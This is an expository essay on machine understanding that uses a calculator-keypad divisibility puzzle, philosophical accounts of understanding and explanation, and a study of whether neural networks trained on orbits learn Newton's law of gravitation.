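# Correct but Unexplained: Machine Understanding and Trust in Machine-Made Discoveries

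## Being right, being justified and being able to explain

Machine understanding is a topic in philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) research. It concerns whether a computer system that gives correct answers also grasps why they are correct, what people lack when they hold such an answer without a reason for it, and when they may still rely on it. The topic has recently become practical. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. The distinctions needed to discuss such a case are much older than computers, and a pocket calculator is enough to illustrate them.

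### Sixteen numbers and the factor 37

In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, the philosopher Marc Lange (2016) considers a calculator keypad without its zero. Typing the three digits of a row, column or main diagonal in order, and then in reverse, produces a six-digit number. The bottom row gives 123321, and the left column, read downwards, gives 741147. There are eight such lines, each of which can be read in two directions, and all sixteen resulting numbers are divisible by 37.

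Someone could get this fact from a machine that prints it and nothing else. They could also do the sixteen divisions (123321 = 37 × 3333, 741147 = 37 × 20031, and so on), or use some algebra that Lange takes from an article in *The Mathematical Gazette*.

The algebra starts from the layout of the keys. Along any line of the keypad the digits change by the same amount at each step: by 1 along a row, by 3 along a column, by 2 or 4 along a diagonal. So call the three digits a, a + d and a + 2d, with d negative when the digits fall. By place value, the six-digit number is

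100000a + 10000(a + d) + 1000(a + 2d) + 100(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a

and collecting the terms gives

111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d).

Since 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37, the number has 37 as a factor whatever a and d are.

The algebra makes the result no more certain than the case check does, because sixteen correct divisions already rule out any exception on the keypad. Lange says explicitly that a proof without explanatory power is just as valid as one that has it. But the algebra relies only on the digits being equally spaced, so it extends the result to cases that nobody has tried. For example, the digits 0, 4 and 8 are equally spaced but form no line on the keypad, and 048840, or 48840, is 37 × 1320. Of the thousand possible triples of digits, fifty are equally spaced (counting triples like 2, 2, 2, where the gap is zero). The algebra proves the result for all fifty at once, including the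 thirty-four that the case check leaves open.

One more line of the same algebra shows what happens when the spacing fails. Suppose the third digit is off by some amount e, as in 1, 2, 4, where e is 1. That digit sits in the thousands place and the hundreds place, so the whole number shifts by 1100e. Since 37 does not divide 1100, and single digits keep e between -18 and 18, the number is divisible by 37 only if e is zero. For example, 124421 leaves a remainder of 27. The number is still divisible by 11 whatever the spacing, because 11 divides 1100. That factor comes from typing the digits forwards and then backwards. The algebra lets a person say which part of the result depends on which part of the set-up, which they could not learn from sixteen divisions, however carefully done.

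Explanations of this kind can leave part of a result unexplained. *Explanation* (2023), a paper on explanation in ethics and logic, discusses a similar curiosity, 12345679 × 36 = 444444444. Long multiplication proves it. A better route uses the fact that 36 is 9 × 4. Multiplying 12345679 by 9 gives a row of nine ones, and multiplying that by 4 gives the row of fours. The same route also yields 12345679 × 63 = 777777777. But the row of ones is still unexplained, as the paper points out. The keypad algebra has a similar gap. It traces the 37 to 1221, which is 11 × 111, but doesn't explain why 37 divides 111.

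### Four things to have

The machine that only prints the fact is correct, but the program inside might print "divisible by 37" for any number at all. It would still be right about all sixteen keypad numbers, and a person who believed it would have a true belief by luck. To be justified, that person needs a reason to think the answer is true. This could be their own check or knowledge that the source is reliable, meaning that it is right in a high share of cases of this kind. The same printout can justify a belief when it comes from a calculator with a long record of correct division, but may not when it comes from a program of unknown origin.

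Someone who does the sixteen divisions has justified the result without relying on anyone else's word. They still lack an explanation, meaning an account of why the result is true, which the algebra provides.

A person can have an explanation on paper without understanding it, because understanding is a state of the reader. A student can copy the algebra into an exam symbol by symbol and still not know whether 0, 3, 6 would work. Philosophers differ on the details, but roughly, understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, well enough to say why something holds and what would change under different conditions. A student who sees at once that 0, 3, 6 will work and 0, 3, 7 will not has that grasp, at least for this small subject.

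Philosophers distinguished justification from explanation as early as Aristotle, who separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008), he considered both logically sound but held that only the second kind gives scientific knowledge. Lange quotes the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, in which Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained about indirect proofs, which establish a claim by deriving a contradiction from its denial. They thought such proofs force readers to agree but leave them unsatisfied, because readers want to know why a thing is so as well as that it is so. Lange also cites research on mathematics education in which students who had proved a result and were convinced of it often still wanted to know why it was true. The mathematician Gale denied that explanatory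 proofs differ from other proofs, though by Lange's account he later changed his mind. Those who accept the difference have rival theories of what makes a proof explanatory.

A person can follow every one of sixteen divisions and be convinced that a result is true without learning why, and Arnauld and Nicole had the same complaint about proofs they could follow perfectly well. This history qualifies a claim that has become common in reporting on machine proofs. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, convincing others that a result is true and explaining why it is true were the same act for most of the history of mathematics, because only someone who followed a proof's reasoning could check it. The article is right about the checking, but following a proof did not guarantee an explanation. With software that checks proofs, people can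 now also have good grounds for accepting a proof whose steps none of them has followed.

### Three questions about a machine's answer

Put a modern AI system in the place of the printing machine, and three separate questions come up:

- Does the system understand what it has produced?
- Do people come to understand the subject through it?
- Are people right to trust it?

Trust of the right sort is warranted trust: reliance for which the person relying has good grounds.

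An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, as a pocket calculator shows. Hardly anyone thinks that a calculator understands division, yet people trust it, and they are right to. It can also help them to understand. Someone who writes down the quotients for the three rows, 3333, 12342 and 21351, may notice that each is a multiple of 33, and one multiplication then gives the common factor 1221. This can lead them to an explanation that the calculator never printed. Conversely, a system might understand the keypad numbers as well as any mathematician, but if it printed only "yes", its users would learn nothing about spacing.

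For people, too, trusting a result is different from understanding it. Anyone who remembers some school algebra can check each step of the keypad explanation, so for that one result they don't need to trust the source, whether it was a professor, a language model or a stranger. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* likens the state of the Riemann proof to a calculator that gives 2 + 2 = 4 to someone who does not know how addition works. The article calls that person lost, which is true if they want to learn arithmetic, but they may still have excellent grounds for relying on the calculator to split a bill. The comparison illustrates the lack of understanding well, but it does not settle whether to trust the proof.

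### Neural networks, language models and opacity

Most of the systems that raise these questions today are neural networks, programs that turn an input, coded as numbers, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Suppose a small one takes the digits of a six-digit number and judges whether 37 divides it. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the digits by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same with those results, and the last layer produces a score for "yes".

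The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures how far the score is from that answer, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a great many examples. No programmer chooses the weights or enters a rule about spacing or division.

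A language model is a neural network, usually a very large one, trained on text. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps to build a whole answer. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. After the initial training on text, developers train the model further, for instance on sample answers, on people's ratings of its output, or on problems whose solutions a program can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls modern AI models "fuzzy and statistical", in contrast to the rigid, literal software that checks proofs. That is a fair description of how models produce their output, but it does not by itself settle whether they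 understand anything.

Such systems are opaque in the sense that people lack a description of the calculation in terms they can reason with, even when they can see every weight. Anyone who has the file can read all the weights in a network and, with enough patience, redo the whole calculation for 123321 on paper. They would work through a long string of correct multiplications and additions and arrive at "yes", but they would probably still have no idea what it was about 123321 that led there. No single weight encodes equal spacing. It might be spread across hundreds of weights, or the network might be using some other feature altogether. If a company publishes weights it had kept secret, the network will still be opaque.

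Opacity is also a different defect from the one in the case check. A patient twelve-year-old can follow all sixteen divisions, but they fail to explain the result because of what they leave out, and making the steps more transparent would not fix that.

### Explaining a result and explaining a process

Someone who asks a machine "why?" may want an explanation of the result, which is an account of why the result is true, or an explanation of the process, which is an account of how the system arrived at its output. Lange makes much the same distinction for people. He notes that explaining why a theorem holds differs from explaining why anyone should believe it, and also from telling the historical or psychological story of how a mathematician discovered it.

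How faithful an account is and how well it explains a result can vary independently. A person with a calculator who is asked how they know about the sixteen numbers may reply that they divided each one by 37. This account of the process is complete, and it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the answer, but it is worthless as an explanation of the result.

A language model asked why 37 divides all the keypad numbers may well give the correct algebra as an explanation. But the algebra may have had no part in producing the model's original "yes". If the training text included a discussion of this puzzle, as it might have, the "yes" could have come from something closer to recall. The reader gains the same insight into the keypad numbers whether or not the algebra produced the "yes", and can test it in the same way.

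The process matters when the reader wants to rely on the next answer. All sixteen keypad numbers read the same backwards as forwards. Suppose a quirk of its training examples has led the small network described above to answer "yes" to any number with that property. It would then get all sixteen right. From a faithful explanation of its process, "it answers yes when the digits are symmetrical", a reader would learn nothing about 37, but could predict that the network would get 124421 wrong, along with the rest of the 950 triples that are not equally spaced.

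## What it is to understand something

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a family who come home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief says that faulty wiring caused the fire. The chief is right, and the boy believes him and has good reason to trust him. The boy therefore knows that the wiring caused the fire, and in that sense he knows why his house burned down. But Pritchard thinks the boy doesn't understand why it burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Grimm retells the case in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, with his own son as the child.

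The difference shows when someone asks what would have happened under other conditions. If the question is whether a circuit breaker would have saved the house, the boy can only repeat that it was the wiring, while the chief can answer that it depends on the fault. A short circuit draws a large current and trips the breaker, but a loose connection can get hot enough to start a fire while drawing no more current than usual.

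Jonathan Kvanvig argues that people can also understand something without knowing it. In a version of his example that Grimm retells, a room is full of falsified history books, and a reader happens to pick the only accurate one. She learns from it that the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America because of their superior horsemanship. Many philosophers would deny that she knows this, because she could so easily have picked a different book. Kvanvig thinks she can still understand why the Comanches dominated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he requires that her grasp be accurate and fit her evidence, but not that the evidence reached her by a reliable route.

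If Kvanvig is right, someone could come to understand a subject through an untrustworthy chatbot, as long as it happened to be correct and they had no sign that it was unreliable. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, disagrees and holds that luck can prevent understanding just as it can prevent knowledge.

### Whether understanding is just more knowledge

An older view, going back at least to Aristotle, is that the boy lacks only further knowledge. Peter Lipton said that people who come to understand why something happened gain "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paulina Sliwa holds that people in cases like the boy's do understand, though perhaps not much.

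Grimm also thinks that the boy and the chief differ only in degree, and compares the boy to himself chopping onions. He thinks he understands why his eyes water, since he can tell that the cause is the onions and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist could add that chopping releases certain sulphur compounds, and predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect. The chemist understands more, but if that meant that Grimm understood nothing, a physicist could say the same of the chemist, and people would understand much less than they ordinarily think they do.

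Grimm's reply concedes a good deal to Pritchard, because he separates two ways of knowing a cause. In his example, someone who relies on a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293 but hasn't seen that the sum could not be anything else. If a friend adds that the sum is *necessarily* 293, they are still taking it on trust. Similarly, the boy may simply accept what the chief says, or he may see that with sound wiring there would have been no fire. Grimm counts only the second as understanding, so hearing more such statements would not be enough. Pritchard rejects this version too, and treats understanding as a cognitive achievement instead of a kind of knowledge.

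In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) builds a formal logic that both sides could use to state their case. At level 1, which Wei calls "minimal understanding" and equates with knowing why, a person has an explanation of a fact. This is all the boy has. Level 2, everyday understanding, also requires an explanation of why the first explanation explains the fact. For the fire, this could be an account of how a bad connection turns current into heat. Higher levels represent stricter standards, such as a scientist's. Since nobody thinks the boy has reached level 2, much of the disagreement about him is over whether level 1 counts as understanding.

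### Grasping a correct explanation

Philosophers disagree more seriously about what the boy would have to gain to understand. Kelp sorts them into "explanationists", who think understanding is essentially knowledge of correct explanations, and "manipulationists", who think it involves a certain kind of ability.

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends a simple explanationist view, on which a person scientifically understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. He treats an explanation as a set of propositions with a certain structure, for instance a deductive argument whose conclusion is the fact to be explained. To grasp the explanation, a person has to grasp that the propositions are true and how they fit together.

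Understanding something requires more than knowing it in the ordinary way. Strevens imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them. This person knows every proposition in the explanation and knows that the argument is valid, but can't see how the derivation goes, so Strevens thinks they don't understand Kepler's laws. Anyone who accepts a long proof only because a computer has checked it is in much the same position.

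The explanation also has to be correct. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Strevens says that even if they follow every step of their own account, they do not understand how the canyon formed.

The weak spot in Strevens's view is the word "grasp". He describes grasping as the basic relation through which a mind is familiar with the world and says that its nature may be the deepest question in philosophy, but he doesn't explain it further. This matters little for students, because teachers have a working sense of when a student has grasped something. Nobody has a comparable sense for machines, so the view doesn't settle whether a machine understands something in the disputed cases.

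### Being able to apply the reason

Alison Hills thinks that understanding why something is so takes "cognitive control" over the link between a fact and its reason. Among other things, a person with this control can give the reason in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Suppose, in her example, that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering that modern farming causes, and that someone believes this on the word of a reliable authority. If a friend asks them about fish, or about animals farmed in better conditions, they may have nothing to say.

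Henk de Regt proposes a related condition, that someone who understands a scientific theory can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who understands that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules will see at once that heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. This condition is hard to apply to computers because everything they do is calculation.

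Some philosophers doubt that abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing a traffic light is red takes an ability, since the person must be able to get the colour right when the light changes.

A more serious objection is that the same performance can have different causes. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) points out that a student can get a perfect exam score by rote. Changed cases make this harder, but a student who knew which ones were coming could memorise those too. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding is the state of mind that explains why someone's competence holds up in new situations, not the competence itself. Hills's abilities would then be good evidence of understanding, but understanding would not consist of them.

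### Holding a compact model that predicts well

Many computer scientists have identified understanding with data compression, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed up as "comprehension is compression". Wilkenfeld defends a philosophical version in *Understanding as Compression*. In his account, a person understands something if they have a compact core of information about it, which he calls a representational kernel, from which they can generate whatever further information they need.

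The keypad numbers are a small example. A list recording whether each of the thousand triples of digits produces a multiple of 37 takes 1,000 bits, one for each yes-or-no entry. The rule "digits equally spaced" can replace the whole list. It takes 21 characters, or 168 bits at eight bits per character, and anyone who has it can regenerate the list.

Queloz and Beckmann think understanding makes compression possible but is not the same as compression. They say a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps the system predict and compress data from that domain. A mental model, in their sense, is an internal representation whose parts relate to one another much as the parts of the domain do. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate on new data, and applicable to a wider range of data.

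They express the trade-off between the size of a model and its accuracy with a formula from information theory:

L(M) + L(D|M)

Here L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data for someone who already has the model. An outcome to which the model gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so a certain outcome takes zero bits and a fair coin toss takes one. For the keypad rule, L(M) is 168 and L(D|M) is zero, because the rule determines every outcome.

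A person who knows only that 50 of the 1,000 entries are "yes" would give every triple a 5 per cent chance. Each "yes" then takes about 4.3 bits to encode and each "no" about 0.07, for a total of about 286 bits. Even with a few more bits for the model itself, that is far shorter than the original list. But this person would give 0, 4, 8 and 0, 4, 9 the same chance, and has learned nothing about spacing.

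The standard objection is that compression does not require understanding. A program that makes .zip files can shrink an astronomy book without understanding anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann use the example of Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions. Kepler reduced them to three laws, but a stenographer could also have shortened them by writing them in shorthand. They reply that every compression exploits some structure, so one has to ask which. Kepler exploited patterns in how the planets move, while the stenographer exploits patterns in the notation, which don't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month.

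The reply seems right, but it means that a short description is not enough to establish understanding of a particular subject. Someone also has to find out what the system's model represents.

The measure of depth also allows two people to agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about how deep its understanding is. An enormous model that predicts better than a small one is deeper in one respect and shallower in another. In describing what people aim for when they form a model, Queloz and Beckmann multiply L(M) by a weight, λ, which a physicist looking for a unifying law may set high and an ethnographer may set low. They call understanding that predicts accurately but is too complex to communicate "opaque understanding", and attribute it to many neural networks. They think human understanding tends to be simpler partly because people have to demonstrate what they understand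 and teach it to others.

Kepler's case tests how far this departs from Strevens's view. Kepler could predict the planets' positions to a small fraction of a degree, but he could not explain why they followed his laws. By Strevens's standard, he did not understand why the laws hold, but by Queloz and Beckmann's, he understood planetary motion, though less deeply than Newton, whose laws also cover moons, comets and falling bodies. These judgements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first is about why a fact holds and the second is about a whole subject.

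### Learning from false models

Catherine Elgin denies that understanding always requires truth. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which leaves out the forces that molecules exert on each other at a distance. The law is therefore strictly false, yet physicists learn a great deal from it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elgin holds that an idealised model gives understanding by exemplifying certain aspects of its subject, even though it misrepresents others. She compares the model to a paint sample in a hardware store, which may differ slightly from the actual shade of jonquil yellow but still shows a customer what the colour is like.

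It is hard to say which falsehoods are harmless, since the creationists' flood is false too. Strevens thinks useful idealisations are not really false once people interpret them properly. A physicist may set the long-range forces to zero to explain Boyle's law, the law that a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks at a fixed temperature. Strevens reads this as the true claim that those forces make no difference to whether the law approximately holds. Likewise, an economist who assumes people are perfectly rational is correct only if human irrationality makes no difference to what is being explained. Strevens adds that this is often far from obvious.

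Elgin's and Strevens's views may be closer than they first appear. Both accept that a model has to get something right but can be wrong about the rest. They differ over whether the useful part is really a true statement expressed indirectly. Their views have similar practical consequences for judging a machine. Errors in its model of a subject do not by themselves rule out understanding; it depends on whether they affect the question at hand.

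### Understanding without being able to explain

Lipton, who had described understanding as knowledge of causes, later argued that a person can understand something without having an explanation of it. One of his examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. From Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards against the stars for some weeks. Someone who plays with an orrery can see that this happens because the Earth, on its faster inner orbit, is overtaking Mars. They may be unable to put this into words, and can perhaps only show other people the orrery. Lipton thought that an explanation must be something a person can make explicit, at least to themselves, so he concluded that this person understands the backward motion but has no explanation of it.

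Strevens replies that a person can grasp a proposition without being able to state it. This person can't communicate the explanation of the backward motion, but someone else could. The reply is plausible, and it protects the simple view. If he is right, though, a person's failure to state an explanation is no longer good evidence that they haven't grasped it, and an observer needs some other sign.

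Queloz and Beckmann avoid the problem by separating understanding, which is having a model, from explaining, which is trying to pass it on. A chess grandmaster may have an excellent model of a position but be unable to say what is in it. Queloz and Beckmann still expect people who understand something to be able to explain it in many cases, and they treat a concise explanation as one sign of understanding. The other signs are accurate prediction, success on hard cases, good answers to "what if" questions, and errors that follow a pattern.

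The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) is famous for giving answers without reasons. In 1913, as a largely self-taught clerk in Madras, he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy a letter with more than a hundred formulas and almost no proofs. His notebooks contain over three thousand results, also with almost no proofs. Bruce Berndt, who spent decades editing the notebooks and supplying proofs with others' help, found very few serious mistakes.

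The historical record suggests that Ramanujan had many reasons for his formulas, though he wrote down few of those reasons and could not articulate some. He had learned much of his mathematics from George Carr's *Synopsis*, which lists thousands of theorems with little or no proof, and he seems to have copied its style. Paper was expensive, so he worked on a slate, wiped it clean, and wrote down only the results. Berndt believes that he had derivations for most of them, though often not rigorous ones. His published papers do contain proofs. But Hardy, who knew him well, reported that Ramanujan reached his results by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction, and could not give a coherent account of the process.

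Ramanujan mistakenly told Hardy that he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with an error that generally stayed small however far one counted. Hardy explained that Ramanujan's theory of primes was what the theory would be if the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann Hypothesis, had no complex zeros. The error came from one specific gap in his knowledge, and Queloz and Beckmann treat patterned errors of this kind as a sign of understanding. But the false claim was in the same letter as many true ones and looked just like them, so even a reader who was sure that Ramanujan understood his subject could not have told which formulas to trust without checking them.

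### The feeling of understanding

None of these philosophers equates understanding with the "aha" feeling that can accompany it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned in the 1960s that an answer can satisfy a questioner completely and still be scientifically inadequate. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, J. D. Trout argued that the sense of understanding is sometimes illusory, so only genuine, correct understanding deserves any credit as a guide to the truth. De Regt holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The creationists have the feeling about the Grand Canyon, and a student may understand a derivation without any "aha".

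Trout's conclusion requires more than occasional illusions, though, because a feeling of understanding that is usually right would still be a useful guide. Experiments suggest that the feeling misleads people often, even about bicycles. It is also likely to be a poor guide to well-written explanations, which can feel satisfying whether or not they are correct. For someone who has just read the keypad algebra, a better test of understanding than the feeling is to predict the result for a triple of digits they have not tried, and then do the division.

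### What a system without reasons would need

If a system gives right answers but no reasons, philosophers who hold these different accounts would need to find out different things about it before saying that it understands. Part of the dispute over machines is therefore about which kind of understanding people mean, and two people can agree about everything a machine does but disagree about whether it understands.

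| Account of understanding | What the system would need | How far right answers without reasons go |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a correct explanation | A correct explanation, and a grasp of how its parts support the result | Not far. A system can be right without having any explanation, though one that has an explanation may be unable to state it. |
| Being able to apply the reason | Right conclusions when the case changes, and the reason in its own words | Part of the way, if the answers cover changed cases. The system would still have to give reasons when someone asked for them. |
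| Holding a compact model that predicts well | A model of the subject itself, and not only of surface patterns in the data | Quite far, if the answers are accurate on new and hard cases. The system doesn't have to put anything into words, but a huge model counts as less deep than a compact one that predicts equally well. |
| Learning from idealised models | A model that gets the relevant features right, even if it is strictly false elsewhere | Some way. Right answers suggest that any falsehoods are harmless for the questions people have asked so far, but they don't show which features the model gets right. |

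## Why good prediction is not yet explanation

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that the same argument can predict an event or explain it, by deducing the event from laws of nature and particular conditions. An astronomer who knows where the Earth and the moon are in March, and how fast they are moving, can deduce from the laws of motion and gravitation that the moon will cover the sun on a certain day in August. The same deduction predicts the eclipse beforehand and explains it afterward. If this "symmetry thesis" is right, anyone who can derive a machine's correct predictions from laws can also explain the predicted events.

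### Barometers, flagpoles and interventions

Philosophers soon found predictions that explain nothing. A storm usually follows a sharp fall in a barometer, so the reading is a good basis for a forecast. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel could answer this example, since "storms follow falling barometers" is hardly a law of nature and fails whenever the barometer is broken.

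Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole leaves no such way out. Light travels in straight lines, so on level ground

height = length of shadow × tan(elevation of the sun).

With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. One can use the same law to derive the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow, and both derivations are equally valid. But the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high, which depends on the reasons of whoever put it up.

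By 1965 Hempel himself doubted that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. He still held that every good explanation could have served as a prediction, though Michael Scriven had disputed this with a medical case. Untreated syphilis leads to paresis, a brain disease, in a minority of patients. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier syphilis, since paresis has no other cause, but would have predicted that the patient would not develop it.

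Wesley Salmon concluded that an explanation has to describe the causal processes that produced the event. Light travels past the pole to the ground, but no causal process runs from the shadow to the pole. James Woodward's interventionist view turns the causal idea into a test. An explanation has to show what would happen if someone intervened on a factor, changing it in a way that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Sawing two metres off the pole would shorten the shadow, but using a lamp to shorten the shadow would not change the pole's height.

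The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks interventions with the word "do". Suppose storms follow 8 out of 10 low barometer readings but occur on only 1 day in 10 overall. Then P(storm | low reading) is 0.8. If someone holds the needle at a low reading every day, storms will still occur on 1 day in 10, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is 0.1.

Bas van Fraassen objected that the direction of explanation depends on context. In a story he tells, a man chooses the height of a tower so that its shadow will fall on a certain terrace. The shadow therefore seems to explain the height. A defender of the causal view can reply that the builder's plan explains the height, because changing the plan would have changed the tower, while changing the actual shadow would not.

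Woodward's test also separates Kepler from Newton. By Kepler's third law, a planet's distance from the sun fixes the length of its year, and any planet as far out as the Earth takes 365 days. Newton's version also contains the mass of the star, M:

T² = 4π²a³ / GM

Here T is the length of the year, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and G is a constant. A planet at the Earth's distance from a star twice as heavy as the sun would complete an orbit in 365/√2, or 258, days. The two versions give almost the same answers for the planets of our sun, so predicting them well does not show which version a forecaster is using.

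### When the false model predicts better

With limited data, an explanatory model may predict worse than a false one. The statistician Galit Shmueli explains why in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). A forecast can go wrong because the model has the wrong form, or because the forecaster estimated its coefficients from too little data. Someone looking for an explanation tries to get the form right, but a forecaster cares only about the total error, which a simpler, false model can reduce.

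Suppose an outcome depends on two factors:

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + noise

The factors are uncorrelated and standardised, so each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance σ². A forecaster who uses both factors has to estimate b₂ from n past observations. The average squared error of that estimate is about σ²/n. Since x₂² averages 1, this adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error of a new prediction. A forecaster who drops x₂ avoids this error but omits the term b₂x₂ from every prediction, which adds b₂² to the expected squared error.

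With n = 50, σ² = 4 and b₂ = 0.2, the costs are:

- keeping x₂: 4/50 = 0.08
- dropping x₂: 0.2² = 0.04

So the false model predicts better. Its advantage is small compared with the noise, which adds 4 to both models' error, and that advantage shrinks as data accumulate. At 100 observations the two models predict equally well, and at 1,000 the error added by keeping x₂ is down to 0.004. But however well the false model predicts, it implies that changing x₂ has no effect on y. If the equation describes causes, raising x₂ by 1 raises y by 0.2.

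The false model has an even greater advantage in prediction when the factors are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, x₁ carries most of the information in x₂, so dropping x₂ adds only 0.04 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.0076 to the expected squared error. The true model then predicts better only with more than about 526 observations. The false model also overstates the effect of x₁ by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If x₁ has no effect of its own, it still predicts the outcome, just as a barometer predicts the weather without changing it.

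Leo Breiman described two cultures among statisticians in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Statisticians in the first assume a model of how nature produced the data and interpret its coefficients, while those in the second treat the mechanism as unknown and judge a method by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman favoured the second culture, and he pointed out that a good fit doesn't single out one explanation. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 factors out of 30, and several of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well while containing quite different factors. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help, because two models can fit all the observations equally well and still predict different results for an intervention nobody has tried.

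### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits would make the step from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's laws. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They left out the planets' tiny pull on one another. They recorded 1,000 observations of each system, at intervals of either a week or six months, and rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 values about two million kilometres apart. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position from the earlier ones. The training data came to 20 billion tokens, or units of input, so the network did not lack data.

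The network accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in position on systems outside the training set. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that just repeats the last position.

To find out what these forecasts were based on, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learned something new. Countless rules fit any small dataset, so a learner has to favour some over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few values of an unknown quantity along an orbit will guess that it depends on the system's state (its masses, relative positions and relative velocities), because in Newtonian mechanics the state determines what happens next. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise in a similar way.

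The researchers therefore created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, where the quantity to predict was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, continuing its training on those examples, and compared the copies' outputs on new orbits. If the network relied on the state, each copy should give similar outputs for two orbits in nearly the same state. Their benchmark was a simple model that received the state directly. The network differed greatly from this benchmark, giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

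They also tested force directly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They fine-tuned the network on the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our eight planets, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 two-body systems. They then ran a symbolic regression on its new predictions. This is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies.

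| Sample | Formula that fits the network's force predictions |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 do not contain distance. The search method can find the right law, since it returned Newton's formula for all five samples when the predictions came from a simple model given the true state. Vafa and colleagues infer that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The evidence for this inference is weaker than the evidence that the network missed Newton's law. All five samples came from one pool of test systems and one fine-tuned network. The search would also return a different formula for each sample if the network's predictions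 were just erratic.

The force-law test allows for the fact that a planet's orbit in these simulations doesn't reveal its mass, which is needed to calculate the force. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same path, but the fine-tuning data included two points from every test system. Those points are enough to fix the unknown masses as a constant factor, leaving only the change with distance to predict. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on two-body systems with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. The recovered formula was m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still not Newton's.

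### Language models on the same task

General language models are trained on a great deal of text about gravity, so Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the task to three of them, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five simulated solar systems, along with the strength of the force at ten of those positions, and had to predict it at the rest. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but did not mention that the numbers were forces.

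Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could have filled the gaps from a single value. In the sample prompt, the squared distance falls from about 728 near the start to 657 at the end, so under that law the force must rise by about 11 per cent. Most of the models' answers were poor. The July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives the recovered formulas as m₁ for o3 and Gemini and 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. None of these formulas involves distance.

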